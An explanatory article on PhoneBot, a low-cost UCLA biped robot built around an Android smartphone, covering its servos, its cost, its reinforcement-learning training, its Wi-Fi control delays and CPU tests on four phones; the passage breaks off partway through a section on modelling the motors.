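# PhoneBot: UCLA's small walking robot that uses a smartphone as its sensors and computer

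## What PhoneBot is and the terms needed to follow it

PhoneBot is a small walking robot that uses an Android smartphone as its camera, motion sensors and main computer. It is 48 cm tall and weighs 1.8 kg with the phone. The phone sits upright on top of two legs, each with six motors. Another motor turns the torso, so the robot can point the camera to one side without moving its feet. PhoneBot can walk, follow a person while keeping them in view, and get up from lying face down. It can also hold a spoken conversation, but only with the help of a laptop.

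Ruochen Hou, Quanyou Wang, Daniel Koh and Dennis Hong built PhoneBot at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Their paper, *PhoneBot* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), posted on 6 October 2026, describes the robot's design and the tests they ran on it. *Ten niewielki robot może używać starego smartfona, jako własny mózg* (Gabiś, 2026) identifies Hou, Wang and Koh as students. Hong is the professor who directs their laboratory, the Robotics and Mechanisms Laboratory (RoMeLa), which has built more than 50 robots. UCLA Magazine's *I, Robot* (2025) lists among them BALLU, a walker with a balloon for a body, and ARTEMIS, which at 2.5 metres per second was the fastest-walking humanoid in the world when it appeared in 2023. In 2025 RoMeLa built a life-size working copy of the robot Cosmo from the Netflix film *The Electric State*.

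The press picked up PhoneBot within days. Guyot (2026), in *Ne jetez plus vos vieux smartphones !*, covered it for the French site Clubic on 9 October; Kardoudi (2026), in *Biped bot uses your old, dusty phone for brains*, for New Atlas on 13 October; and Udinmwen (2026), in *UCLA researchers built a $400 humanoid robot around cheap phone technology*, for TechRadar on 18 October. Such reports are useful as plain descriptions but add little independent evidence. Gabiś, for example, credits New Atlas, and Antipov (2026), in *Android ожил. Старому смартфону приделали ноги*, retells the paper. Some reports also use AI-generated pictures. New Atlas led with one, and Parolari (2026), in *Millones de móviles Android suelen terminar olvidados*, opens with a ChatGPT illustration of the robot on a desk, though real photographs follow further down.

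Most of this coverage, like the paper itself, calls PhoneBot a humanoid, which here means that it has two legs and a torso. Because it has no arms, "biped", a robot that walks on two legs, describes it better. Hou and colleagues list adding lightweight arms as future work.

### Why build a robot around a phone

Small humanoids are expensive for a school or a student project. Gabiś puts machines of roughly this size at $3,500 to $13,800. Hou and colleagues say few classrooms and laboratories use humanoids because of the price of the hardware, the complicated sensing systems and the amount of computing the robots need. A conventional humanoid carries a camera, a motion sensor and a computer as separate parts. Somebody has to buy these parts, mount them, wire them together and write software to coordinate them.

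A phone already contains all of these in one case, along with a battery, a wireless link, a microphone, a speaker and a touchscreen. Hou and colleagues add that the phone industry maintains the operating system, releases new hardware every year, and supplies a second-hand market where last year's devices are cheap. OpenBot, a 2020 project, had already put Android phones on small wheeled bodies.

Legs make the job harder, though, because a biped in the middle of a step may fall over if its software stalls for a moment, whereas a wheeled robot would only roll a little too far or stop. The phone's readings and calculations therefore have to help keep PhoneBot upright, as well as recognise people and plan a route.

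A phone also cannot replace the motors. The designers chose cheap ones to keep the cost of the body, without the phone, at about $400. According to the paper, the motors' limited strength restricts what the robot can carry and how briskly it can move. Much of the technical work went into getting the robot to walk on weak motors, and readers need some terms to follow that work.

### One fiftieth of a second

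While PhoneBot walks, the phone calculates the next angle for each joint fifty times a second. Most of the terms in this subject describe some part of that 0.02-second cycle.

A degree of freedom is one independent movement that a robot can make. A door has one, because it can only swing on its hinges. PhoneBot has 13, including six in each leg, so in each interval the phone outputs a list of 13 angles. It takes three numbers to say where a foot is (how far forward, how far to the side, how high) and three more to say which way it points and tilts, so a leg with six motors can in principle set its foot down anywhere within reach, at any angle the joints allow.

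Each joint has its own servo: a motor, gears, a position sensor and a small controller in one case. The phone sends the servo a target angle, not an amount of force. The controller then drives the joint towards that angle and resists movement away from it.

Whether a servo reaches its target angle depends on torque, the turning force at the joint. Torque is measured in newton-metres (N·m), and one newton-metre is roughly the effect of hanging a 100-gram weight from the end of a one-metre lever. PhoneBot weighs about 18 newtons. If it stands on one bent leg with its weight acting 5 cm in front of or behind the knee, the knee servo has to supply about 0.9 N·m just to keep the leg from folding. Cheap servos also lose torque as they turn faster, as Antipov points out. A walking robot needs movements that are both quick and strong, so a joint may reach its angle late or never.

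The phone has to determine how the robot is leaning before it can set any angles. Every modern smartphone has an inertial measurement unit, or IMU, which combines a gyroscope and an accelerometer. The gyroscope measures how fast the phone is rotating, and the accelerometer registers the pull of gravity along with any other acceleration. Phones use these sensors to rotate the picture when someone tips them on their side. PhoneBot's phone is rigidly attached to the torso, so it leans by the same amount as the robot, and its IMU can serve as the robot's own.

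What turns these readings into angles is the policy, a neural network that takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. For walking, the input list contains:

- the rate of rotation and the direction of gravity, both from the IMU
- the state of the joints, as the servos report it
- a pair of clock values that mark how far each leg is through its stride
- a command of three numbers: speed forwards, speed sideways and rate of turn.

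The output is the 13 target angles. The phone sends them over Wi-Fi to a single-board computer in the body, which passes them to the servos, and then the next interval begins. PhoneBot has separate policies for walking, standing up and aiming the camera.

Engineers don't write the rules inside such a network by hand, and they can't easily work them out afterwards. Hong told UCLA Magazine in 2025, before PhoneBot appeared, that with a robot like ARTEMIS the engineers build every element and know what makes things go wrong. Hong said of the newer AI models, "we know they work but we are not quite sure how". Engineers can't tell whether the robot will stay on its feet by inspecting a policy, so they have to run it and count how often the robot falls.

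### How the policy learns to walk

The training method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. A program lets the policy control the robot, scores the result, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. During training, the policy produces a bell curve around a preferred target for each joint, and the program draws the actual target at random from that curve so that the robot keeps trying slightly different movements.

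The score for one interval is the reward. PhoneBot's walking reward is a weighted sum of more than two dozen terms, some of them payments and some of them fines, and a few are enough to show how it works. The robot earns 0.5 for every interval in which it has not fallen. It earns up to 4 for moving at the commanded speed, according to the formula

4 × exp(−(speed error)² / σ)

where σ is a constant that sets how forgiving the term is. An error of zero earns the full 4, and the payment shrinks towards nothing as the error grows. There is also a fine for leaning, equal to 10 times the square of the part of gravity that no longer points straight down through the body. If gravity is an arrow of length one, a lean of 10 degrees costs about 0.3 and a lean of 20 degrees about 1.2, which is more than the robot earns for staying up.

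The program multiplies each interval's total by 0.02 and adds up the results over the whole attempt. Twenty seconds of walking is 1,000 intervals, so staying up that long earns 10 points, and matching the commanded speed throughout earns another 80. A robot that stood still when commanded to walk would earn the 10 points but miss most of the 80, which pushes the policy to walk.

Training this way takes a huge number of attempts, and most of the early ones end in a fall. Hou and colleagues trained their walking policies for about half a billion intervals, which would take a physical robot nearly four months of walking day and night. They instead used a simulation, a program that calculates how a model of the robot would move. A simulation can run many copies of the model at once, and falls don't damage any hardware.

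The policy then has to work on the real robot, a step roboticists call sim-to-real transfer. It can easily fail there if the simulation models the robot inaccurately. For example, if the simulated knee is stronger than the real one, the policy may learn a gait (a repeating pattern of steps) that works in simulation but makes the real robot fall. Parolari explains that the PhoneBot team built the limits of the real servos into the simulation so that the policy would not learn movements the robot could not perform.

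Training involves many random choices, including the draws from the bell curves, and a computer generates them all from a starting number called the seed. The same method can produce a different walk when the seed changes. In one version of the PhoneBot training, some seeds led to a policy that lifted the swinging foot properly, while others led to one that dragged it along the floor. A single good run could therefore be luck, and Hou and colleagues trained each version they compared with five different seeds.

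### What the authors claim, and on what evidence

Hou and colleagues claim three contributions: a cheap, open design for a small humanoid, a training method that accounts for its weak motors, and an Android application that they tested on four phones.

The team has put the design drawings, parts list and 3D-printing files on the project's website. Anyone can use them to build the robot or price its parts, which makes them a good kind of evidence for the cost. The paper also calls the platform reproducible, which is harder for the team to establish itself because the test is whether another group can build a working PhoneBot from the files.

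The paper's most careful experiment tests the training method. In simulation, it compares policies trained with and without mirrored data, meaning an extra copy of each movement with left and right swapped. Both versions use the same realistic model of the weak servos, so the comparison can show the effect of mirroring but not of the servo model. Policies trained with the servo model did run on the physical robot, which supports the model indirectly. Hou and colleagues show photographs of the robot walking, tracking a person and standing up, but do not report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded.

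Hou and colleagues ran the application on an Honor 9 from 2017 and three cheap prepaid phones, and recorded how much of each phone's processor the various tasks used. These measurements are direct evidence on whether an inexpensive phone has enough computing power for the job, but they don't cover how well the robot walked with each phone.

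## The published design: body, motors, electronics and cost

PhoneBot is 483 mm tall, 183 mm wide and 125 mm deep. The phone serves as the torso, and almost everything below it is leg.

PhoneBot weighs 1.8 kg, including the phone. Its thirteen motors weigh 57.2 grams each, or about 744 grams in total, which is 41% of the robot's weight. A typical phone adds about 200 grams, leaving less than 900 grams for the frame, electronics and battery. Twelve of the motors drive the legs, and this much weight in the legs disturbs the robot's balance whenever it swings one forward.

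### What each joint does

Engineers name a joint after the way it turns. Yaw is a turn to the left or right, as when a person shakes their head. Roll is a tilt to one side, and pitch is a swing forwards or backwards, as in a nod. Each of PhoneBot's hips has one joint of each kind. The knee has only a pitch joint, and the ankle has one pitch joint and one roll joint.

| Joint | What it moves | Range |
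|---|---|---|
| Hip yaw | Turns the whole leg, so that the toes point in or out | 90° each way |
| Hip roll | Swings the leg out to the side and back | 90° each way |
| Hip pitch | Swings the thigh forwards or backwards | 123° forwards, 90° backwards |
| Knee pitch | Bends the leg, which lifts the foot | 90° each way |
| Ankle pitch | Tips the toes up or down | 90° each way |
| Ankle roll | Tilts the sole to the left or right | 90° each way |
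| Torso yaw | Turns the phone to the left or right | 90° each way |

To take an ordinary step, the robot uses its roll joints to shift its weight over one foot. The other leg's hip then swings its thigh forward while the knee bends to lift the foot off the floor. As the leg tilts, the ankle turns the other way to keep the sole level, so the foot lands flat. Hip yaw lets the robot place a foot at an angle to walk round a corner.

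Hou and colleagues describe the layout as a conventional serial one, meaning the joints follow one another down the leg. This is simple to build, but the hip motors have to move the knee and ankle motors as well as the leg. The two legs are mirror images, a symmetry the team later used in training.

The hip pitch joint has the widest range because it has to fold the leg up against the body. Hou and colleagues give deep crouching, long forward swings of the leg, and getting up after a fall as the reasons for the range beyond 90 degrees. When the robot crouches with its thighs horizontal, its hips are well behind its feet, and it will topple backwards unless it leans its trunk forward. The horizontal thighs account for 90 degrees at the hip, and a forward lean of 30 degrees brings the angle to 120.

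The robot has no neck, so it turns at a torso joint to keep a moving person in view. Without this joint, it would have to twist at both hips or step round on the spot. Gabiś says the joint also helps the robot avoid sudden movements that would probably make it lose its balance. If the person moves more than 55 degrees to one side, the robot starts stepping to turn its feet as well.

The torso joint also makes the motion sensor's readings harder to interpret, because the sensor turns with the phone. If the torso has turned 90 degrees to the left and the robot begins to tip over its toes, the phone registers a tilt to its right. The policy can allow for the twist because its inputs include the angle of the torso joint. Commands are also relative to the phone, so "forwards" means the direction the phone is facing, whichever way the feet point.

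The robot has no joint for tilting the phone up or down, so to look up at a person's face from a height of 48 cm, it has to lean its whole trunk back by adjusting its legs.

### One cheap servo, thirteen times

Every joint uses the same servo, the DYNAMIXEL XL430-W250-T, made by the South Korean company ROBOTIS. Its plastic case measures 46.5 × 34 × 28.5 mm. The motor inside spins fast but produces little torque, so gears convert 258.5 turns of the motor into one slower, stronger turn of the output shaft. With no load, the shaft turns at 57 revolutions per minute, so a quarter turn takes about a quarter of a second. A sensor divides each revolution into 4,096 steps, so the servo can measure its angle to within a tenth of a degree.

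The servo's stall torque, the most it can exert, is 1.4 N·m. It reaches this only when the shaft is not moving, and it can't sustain it for long because a stalled motor draws a heavy current and heats up. The bent knee in the earlier example needed nearly two thirds of this torque just to hold its position. The simulation in which the robot learned to walk limits moving joints to less than the stall torque.

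The servo's 1.4 N·m torque figure applies at 11.1 volts. ROBOTIS rates the same servo at 1.5 N·m at 12 volts but only 1.0 N·m at 9 volts, so the robot's legs get weaker as its battery runs down.

Hou and colleagues chose the XL430 for its price, and they had few alternatives in the maker's catalogue. In May 2026, ROBOTIS's *DYNAMIXEL XL Series* page listed the XL430 at $27.50 and the smaller XL330-M288 at almost the same price. Unlike the XL430, the XL330 can control the current through its motor, and therefore roughly how hard it pushes, but its stall torque is only 0.60 N·m, too little for that bent knee. The next model up, the XC430, has metal gears and lasts longer, but it cost $137.89 in September 2026, according to ROBOTIS's *DYNAMIXEL X-Series* page. Thirteen of them would cost nearly $1,800.

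The XL430 was therefore the cheapest servo in the range that could hold the robot up, and the designers accepted its drawbacks, including plastic gears in a robot that will sometimes fall. Hou and colleagues do not report how long the servos last or whether any broke.

### The second computer

The phone communicates with the rest of the robot only over Wi-Fi, through the single-board computer. All thirteen servos share one data line to that computer, so it must address them in turn. It passes on each servo's target angle and reads its current position, then sends the positions to the phone. A person can steer the robot with a gamepad, whose signals travel over the same Wi-Fi link.

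Hou and colleagues say they left out the cable to avoid "hardware limitations in wired connections" and to let the robot work with different phones. They don't specify the limitations, but some are easy to guess. A phone usually has one socket, which it also needs for charging, and its position varies between models. A phone also can't connect directly to a servo's data line, so a wired version would need an adapter. With a wireless link, changing the phone mostly means installing the application and fitting the new phone into the mount.

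Using a phone means the robot needs a second computer and a second battery, since the phone can't power the motors. The robot also depends on a radio link to deliver new joint angles fifty times a second.

Many descriptions of PhoneBot leave out its second computer, so readers could easily conclude that the phone is the only one. Kardoudi's headline says the robot uses a phone "for brains", and Gabiś describes the phone as the main unit without mentioning another. A caption in the paper itself says that PhoneBot uses a smartphone "as its onboard computer".

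The robot has fifteen processors on board, counting the phone, the single-board computer and the 72 MHz microcontroller in each servo. When the robot holds a conversation, a nearby laptop turns speech into text and runs the language model that composes the reply.

The headline is still fair in one respect, because the phone does the jobs that would otherwise require an expensive computer. It runs the policies, processes the camera image and works out where the robot is. PhoneBot still needs a single-board computer in its body, but that computer does not choose any movements and can be very modest.

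### Where the $400 goes

Hou and colleagues list each servo at $23.90. Thirteen servos at that price cost $310.70, more than three quarters of the body's $400 cost, leaving about $89 for the rest of the body.

The servo used to cost more. ROBOTIS's *XL430 Price Change & X-Series Accessories* (2020) announced a cut from $49.90 to $44.90 from January 2021, but RobotShop still listed the servo at $49.90 in December 2024 (*ROBOTIS DYNAMIXEL XL430-W250-T Smart Servo Actuator*). At that price, the servos alone would have cost $648.70 and the same body about $738, so a $400 PhoneBot would hardly have been possible then. The big drop seems to have come in the middle of 2025, when the XL430 became "notably more affordable", according to Knittle's *2025 DYNAMIXEL Roundup* (2025) on the company's website. Knittle does not give the new price.

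The $23.90 price also doesn't match the $27.50 per servo that ROBOTIS's American shop was charging in May 2026. At that price, thirteen servos cost $357.50, and the body costs about $447 if the other parts still come to $89. The shop's September page does not show the XL430, but prices for the related XL330 and 2XL430 were the same as in May, so the XL430's price probably was too.

The $27.50 price is 15% higher than $23.90, and the difference may be an import tax. The 2XL430 combines two such servos in one case, and ROBOTIS sold it for $149.39. RobotShop lists the same price on its page *ROBOTIS DYNAMIXEL 2XL430-W250-T Smart Servo Actuator* and says it includes American tariffs. Removing a 15% markup turns $149.39 into $129.90, a more usual price, and turns the XC430's $137.89 into $119.90. So $23.90 looks like the price before tariffs, though neither ROBOTIS nor Hou and colleagues have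 confirmed this.

Prices in Europe vary even more. Funduinoshop's *DYNAMIXEL XL430-W250-T* page listed the servo at €42.81 in June 2026, including sales tax, or about €557 for thirteen. In Britain, RoboSavvy's *Dynamixel XL430-W250-T* page listed it at £27.20 in January, apparently also with tax, or about £354 for thirteen. A school that wants to build a PhoneBot should get a local quote for the servos before relying on the $400 figure.

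The paper does not break down the remaining $89, which has to cover the single-board computer, the battery, the electronics that connect them to the servos, and the frame. Each servo comes with a cable and a few screws, but the budget is still tight. XLeRobot's *Bill of Material*, the parts list for another low-cost robot, allows $79 for a Raspberry Pi single-board computer. A board at that price would leave only $10 for everything else. The team must have used a cheaper one, which is plausible because smaller boards cost much less and PhoneBot's mainly relays messages.

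It is also unclear how much the $400 leaves out. The total on the XLeRobot list explicitly excludes 3D printing, tools, shipping and taxes. Hou and colleagues name only the phone as an exclusion and do not say whether their figure covers printing the frame, tools or delivery. They bought three prepaid phones for about $50 to $80 each, so a builder without a spare phone would spend roughly $450 to $480 in all, at the paper's servo price. Anyone who wants the robot to talk and doesn't own a laptop would have to buy one too. The paper does not mention paying for assembly, which students would probably do in a school or university laboratory.

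### What the team has released

Hou and colleagues write that they have released the hardware design and software, and they direct readers to the project's website, phonebot.dev. By early December 2026, no code repository, parts list or licence for PhoneBot had turned up outside that site, nor had any report of another group building one.

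## How the phone runs the robot, and what was measured on four phones

PhoneBot's Android application has to calculate the next joint angles on time. Its other tasks, such as finding people in the camera image, are less urgent and can run more slowly, because the robot does not fall if one of them is late.

### One control cycle

At the start of each 20-millisecond cycle, the app reads the phone's gyroscope and accelerometer. It combines these readings with the latest servo data into a list of 52 numbers for the walking policy. Of these, 39 concern the joints: 13 angles, 13 speeds and the 13 outputs of the previous cycle. The other 13 are the motion-sensor readings, the command and the clock values.

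The previous outputs are useful because the joints always lag a little behind their commands. A knee that is straight now may already have been commanded to bend, which its current angle doesn't show. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026), a study of control over imperfect networks, cites an older mathematical result that if commands take a fixed number of cycles to act, a list of that many past commands gives a policy the information it needs to allow for the delay. PhoneBot's list holds one past command per joint, which is enough for a delay of one cycle.

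The app passes the 52 numbers to TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running trained networks on phones. The network returns 13 numbers, one for each joint, and each is an offset from that joint's normal standing angle. For example, an output of 0.1 for the knee sets its target 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, from the standing angle. When the command is close to zero, the app sets both legs' clocks to the same fixed value, and the same network keeps the robot standing still.

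The phone sends the 13 targets to the single-board computer over Wi-Fi using UDP, a simple protocol that doesn't confirm delivery or resend lost messages. The main alternative, TCP, resends lost messages and holds back later ones until the lost ones arrive. That suits a web page, but on the robot it would delay current joint angles to wait for outdated ones.

At fifty messages a second, this sort of control uses only 2 to 3 kilobytes per second, according to Purves and Liò. Any Wi-Fi network can carry that, so the concern is whether each message arrives on time.

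### Late and lost messages

A standing robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum. Once it starts to lean, gravity makes it lean faster. If PhoneBot's weight acts 25 cm above the floor, about half its height, and its legs stay stiff, a growing lean doubles roughly every 0.11 seconds, or every five to six cycles. A standing adult's lean takes about twice as long to double, because a taller pendulum falls more slowly.

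Losing one message should do little harm, because the servos keep moving toward the last targets they received and a complete new list arrives 20 milliseconds later. But if six messages in a row are lost, a lean can double before the legs respond. This is more dangerous mid-step, when the old targets may hold up a foot that should be coming down to catch the robot.

Hou and colleagues report neither the delay on PhoneBot's Wi-Fi link nor the share of messages it loses. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) compares Wi-Fi with a cable on an industrial arm that sends a message every 8 milliseconds. Over the cable, 10,000 messages arrived between 7.8 and 8.6 milliseconds apart. Over Wi-Fi, the gaps ranged from 0.2 to 127 milliseconds. These are the extremes, and the arm used TCP, so UDP might have avoided some of the longest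 gaps. Still, PhoneBot would lose six cycles to a gap of 127 milliseconds.

Purves and Liò timed a full control loop between a Raspberry Pi and a desktop computer, from sending a sensor reading to receiving the command based on it. The median was 8.7 milliseconds over a cable and 34.5 milliseconds over ordinary Wi-Fi, where one loop in twenty took longer than 68.2 milliseconds. PhoneBot's motion sensor is inside the phone, so the policy gets fresh information about the robot's tilt even when the Wi-Fi link is slow. The joint readings still have to travel to the phone over Wi-Fi, and the resulting commands have to travel back to the legs.

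To measure the effect of such delays, Purves and Liò trained policies to balance a simulated pole on a cart, where the maximum score was 500. Policies trained without delay averaged 495 with no network and 173 when their messages crossed real Wi-Fi. They scored only 288 over a cable, so Wi-Fi was only part of the cause. Training with random delays and message losses raised the Wi-Fi score to 442.

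Purves and Liò also conclude, on weaker evidence, that irregular delays and lost messages do more damage than a steady delay. On a deliberately worsened network, policies trained with irregular delays scored 315. Those trained with a steady delay scored 218 in one experiment and 275 in another, but scores varied by around 50 points between training runs.

The effect of a delay also depends on how the robot walks. *LoComposition* (2026) describes a test of two walking policies for a simulated four-legged robot with an extra delay of 20 milliseconds, exactly one PhoneBot cycle. Neither policy had been trained with this delay. One used a gait with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, and its average speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47. In one run over rough ground with this policy, the robot tipped over after about five seconds. The other policy always kept at least one foot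 on the ground, and its error rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, warn that a late command can make a humanoid fall. They think planning can go through a remote server, but balance needs fast control on the robot itself. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Remote Whole-Body Control with 5G Edge Computing*, simulated a humanoid with its main controller on a nearby server and a simpler one on the robot. This split made balancing and walking more reliable when the wireless link was slow or irregular. PhoneBot also splits control, with a controller in each servo that keeps working between messages. But that controller only drives a joint towards its target angle and can't correct a lean.

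Music, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Design of a Networked Controller for a Two-Wheeled Inverted Pendulum Robot*, balanced a two-wheeled Lego robot by controlling it over office Wi-Fi, using UDP and a 35-millisecond cycle. The robot stayed upright after losing three messages in a row because every message also contained planned commands for the next few cycles. Its typical tilt error was 1.1 degrees, compared with 0.7 when it ran the controller itself. Hou and colleagues do not mention sending PhoneBot commands in advance.

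*Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes* (2019) describes a pendulum on a cart that received a command every 20 milliseconds. The pendulum stayed upright when three quarters of the messages were lost at random. The effect of losing 40 messages in a row depended on how the pendulum was moving when the gap began, and recovery usually took one to two seconds. A biped has less freedom to recover because it has to put a foot in the right place at the right time.

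Engineers can also prepare a policy for delay during training. For example, *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) describes training a larger humanoid with random command delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds. Hou and colleagues probably did something similar, because they list "delay" among the disturbances they switched off for one evaluation, but they do not give its size. PhoneBot did walk, so the delays were tolerable where the team filmed it. Walking could be harder in a classroom where thirty laptops share the network, and a teacher has no delay figure to check the network against.

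### How good a phone's motion sensor is

The phone's sensors also have timing errors, but most are much smaller than Wi-Fi's. *A Side-channel Analysis of Sensor Multiplexing for Covert Channels and Application Profiling* (2021) reports how evenly three Android phones delivered their sensor readings. The gyroscopes were among the least regular sensors. On the worst phone, a Moto G5, the intervals between readings were off by up to about 5%, or a quarter of a millisecond at 200 readings a second.

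A phone may also repeat old readings, which is a less obvious problem. *Distributed network of smartphone sensors* (2025) describes a phone model whose gyroscope appeared to deliver 400 readings a second but took only 50 and filled the gaps with copies. A gyroscope like that could give a PhoneBot a reading that was already a full cycle old.

Accuracy varies between phones too. *Evaluation of Smartphone IMUs for Small Mobile Search and Rescue Robots* (2019) compares three phones with dedicated motion sensors on a moving robot. Two of the phones drifted more than one dedicated sensor, the MTi-30, did in its best result, but less than it did in its worst. The third phone behaved abnormally. A phone can be as good as a dedicated sensor, but anyone building a PhoneBot should test their particular phone before relying on it to keep the robot upright.

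### Seeing, mapping and talking

The app finds people and objects using ML Kit and MediaPipe, two sets of ready-made vision software from Google that run on the phone. Object detection draws a box around each thing it recognises. Pose estimation locates parts of a person's body, such as the shoulders and hips.

A person's position in the picture shows which way the camera has to turn. If the camera's view is 70 degrees wide and the person is at the right-hand edge, the phone has to turn about 35 degrees to the right to centre them. The camera-aiming policy takes the remaining horizontal and vertical error as input in place of the walking command. If the robot has to step round to face someone, it stops stepping once they are within 30 degrees of straight ahead, and the torso joint turns the rest of the way.

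It is unclear which camera the robot uses for detection. Hou and colleagues write that it uses the rear camera, but in their caption for a photograph of the robot tracking a person, they name the front camera. The choice affects how people use the robot, because if the rear camera faces forwards, the touchscreen faces away from the person the robot is following.

The robot works out its position with ARCore, Google's augmented reality software, which uses a form of SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). ARCore picks out distinctive points in the image, such as the corner of a table, and calculates the camera's movement from the way they shift between frames. A small movement in a small room can look the same in images from a single camera as a large movement in a large room, so ARCore uses the accelerometer, which measures actual acceleration, to determine the scale. The motion sensors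 also track quick movements between frames.

Walking is hard for this method because every step shakes the camera. The software also has to match each image with the motion readings from the same instant. *The Mobile AR Sensor Logger for Android and iOS Devices* (2020) reports that the camera and motion-sensor clocks on the phones tested differed by up to 30 milliseconds. If a robot is rocking at 50 degrees per second, a 30-millisecond difference causes an error of 1.5 degrees unless the software corrects for it.

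Hou and colleagues report that ARCore "remained stable" while PhoneBot walked and that they saw no obvious loss of quality. They describe these trials as qualitative and give no position error. A simple way to measure it would be to walk the robot in a loop back to a mark on the floor and check how far ARCore's position estimate is from the mark.

In a conversation, the phone records the person's voice and sends it over Wi-Fi to the laptop, where a program called whisper.cpp turns it into text. A large language model writes a reply, and a program called Piper turns the reply into speech, which the phone plays through its speaker.

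Hou and colleagues say the language model runs on the laptop, but they also say the laptop holds the API key, a password that lets a program use an online service. The model may therefore run on a company's servers, with the laptop passing text back and forth. Keeping the key off the phone is sensible in an open project, because anyone who downloaded the app could otherwise extract the key and run up charges. The team hopes eventually to run a suitable language model on the phone.

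### The test on four phones

For each phone, Hou and colleagues recorded the percentage of the main processor's capacity that each function used (CPU use). "Idle" means the app was open with nothing running, and "interaction" covers what the phone does in dealing with people.

| Phone | Released | Idle | IMU | Policy | Vision | SLAM | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honor 9 | July 2017 | 1.1% | 12.1% | 9.8% | 17.9% | did not run | 2.5% |
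| moto g 2024 | March 2024 | 0.8% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 16.7% | 25.2% | 4.3% |
| Galaxy A16 5G | October 2024 | 0.8% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 17.6% | 28.3% | 5.2% |
| moto g 2025 | January 2025 | 0.4% | 13.4% | 10.3% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 3.6% |

Walking needs only the motion sensors and the policy, which together used 15% to 24% of the processor, depending on the phone. SLAM was the most demanding function on every phone that could run it. Interaction used little of the processor, as expected, since a laptop does the heavy computation.

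The moto g 2025 had the least spare capacity. Its five functions add up to about 77%, which suggests that even this phone could run them all at once. The sum is a rough estimate, because Hou and colleagues report no run with all the functions on. The true figure could be lower, because SLAM also reads the motion sensors and the sum may count that work twice. It could also be higher, because programs that run together compete for memory and slow each other down.

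The oldest phone, the Honor 9, was about as capable by this measure as the moto g 2025. Without SLAM, its functions add up to about 42%, compared with 43% for the moto g. The Honor 9 was an expensive model when it launched in China in 2017 at about $340, while the moto g 2025 is a $50 prepaid phone.

The motion-sensor figures are for 200 readings a second, but the walking policy uses only 50. Reading the sensors at that lower rate might reduce the figures for walking. The higher rate matches a limit that Android places on motion sensors, which *Glitch in Time* (2024) discusses as a protection against eavesdropping through them.

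### What CPU use cannot show

Each of these phones has an eight-core processor. Some Android tools count all eight cores together as 100%, while others count each core as 100%, so that a fully busy phone shows 800%. Hou and colleagues do not say which kind they used. On the moto g 2025, the policy's 10.3% could mean about 2 milliseconds of one core's time in each 20-millisecond cycle, which is comfortable, or more than 16, which would leave little room for delays if one core did all the work.

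Short stalls also don't show up in an average. Android can briefly interrupt an app to do something else, such as install an update. A pause of a tenth of a second would hardly change a phone's average CPU use, but the robot would miss five cycles. The useful measurement would be the time between successive commands over several minutes of walking, including the longest gap.

The vision results don't include a frame rate. All four phones used between 15% and 18% of their processors for detection, but one might have been analysing thirty images a second and another only five. At five images a second, a person walking past at 1.4 metres per second would move 28 cm between images.

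The results could get worse over time because phones slow their processors when they get hot, and PhoneBot's phone may have its camera, screen and Wi-Fi on at once. Hou and colleagues do not say how long they ran each function, so the test doesn't show whether a phone could keep up through an hour-long lesson.

They also don't report battery life for the phone or the body. The robot stops working when either battery runs out.

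### Old phones and cheap new ones

Only the Honor 9 was an old phone. The other three were between one and a half and two and a half years old when the paper came out. They were locked to the American carriers Tracfone and Total Wireless, but this doesn't affect the robot because it uses only Wi-Fi.

Hou and colleagues accurately call the four phones "old or low-cost", but the press focused on "old". New Atlas filed Kardoudi's article about an "old, dusty phone" under recycling, and Guyot told readers to stop throwing old smartphones away. TechRadar gave Udinmwen's article an alternative headline about "an old $50 Android smartphone", which confuses the old phone, an Honor 9, with a recent one that cost $50. The evidence for reusing an old phone comes only from the Honor 9.

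That handset, the Honor 9, was also the only one that could not run SLAM. Hou and colleagues explain that ARCore depends on Google's services, which are unavailable on that phone in the United States. The phone's speed did not cause the failure, so an equally old phone with Google's services might have run SLAM. Object detection, the motion sensors and the policy all worked on the Honor 9. A PhoneBot with this phone can still run the walking software, but it cannot track its position.

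Other old phones could fail for different reasons. ARCore works only on models that Google has approved, and many cheap phones were never approved. An app also needs a minimum version of Android, and manufacturers stop providing new versions after a few years. Hou and colleagues do not state PhoneBot's minimum, but it can't be very recent, since the Honor 9 meets it. Some older budget phones have no gyroscope, so the robot can't walk with them.

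Batteries are a problem even in good phone models. A worn battery holds less charge and may also supply too little current when the processor is busy, causing the phone to shut down without warning. PhoneBot would probably fall if this happened while it was walking.

A school that wants ten robots may therefore do better to buy identical cheap phones. The students could all use the same instructions and the same kind of mount, and the teacher would have only one model to check for ARCore support. An old phone makes more sense for someone building one robot if they already own a suitable one and can test it first. This would save them about $50.

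The saving in electronic waste is harder to establish, and Hou and colleagues do not try to measure it. An old phone from a drawer gets a second use, but a school that buys new prepaid phones for its robots adds to the number of devices in the world. Either way, the builder also needs thirteen new servos, a single-board computer and another battery. A fair estimate would have to include those parts and account for whether the old phone would otherwise have been passed to another user, recycled or left in the drawer.

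## How the motors were modelled and the robot trained in simulation

Hou and colleagues modelled the XL430 servo in their simulation so that the policies would not rely on strength the real servos lack. They used MJX, a version of the MuJoCo physics simulator that runs on graphics processors.

### Why torque falls with speed

A turning electric motor also acts as a generator. It produces a voltage that opposes the battery's, which leaves less to drive current through the motor's windings. Torque is proportional to current, so it falls as the motor speeds up. Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, use equations that combine into

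torque = k × (voltage − k × speed) / resistance

where k is a constant of the motor. At a certain speed the two voltages cancel, and the motor has no torque left to go any faster. The XL430 gets there at 5.97 radians per second (rad/s), which is the 57 revolutions per minute on its data sheet. One radian is about 57 degrees.

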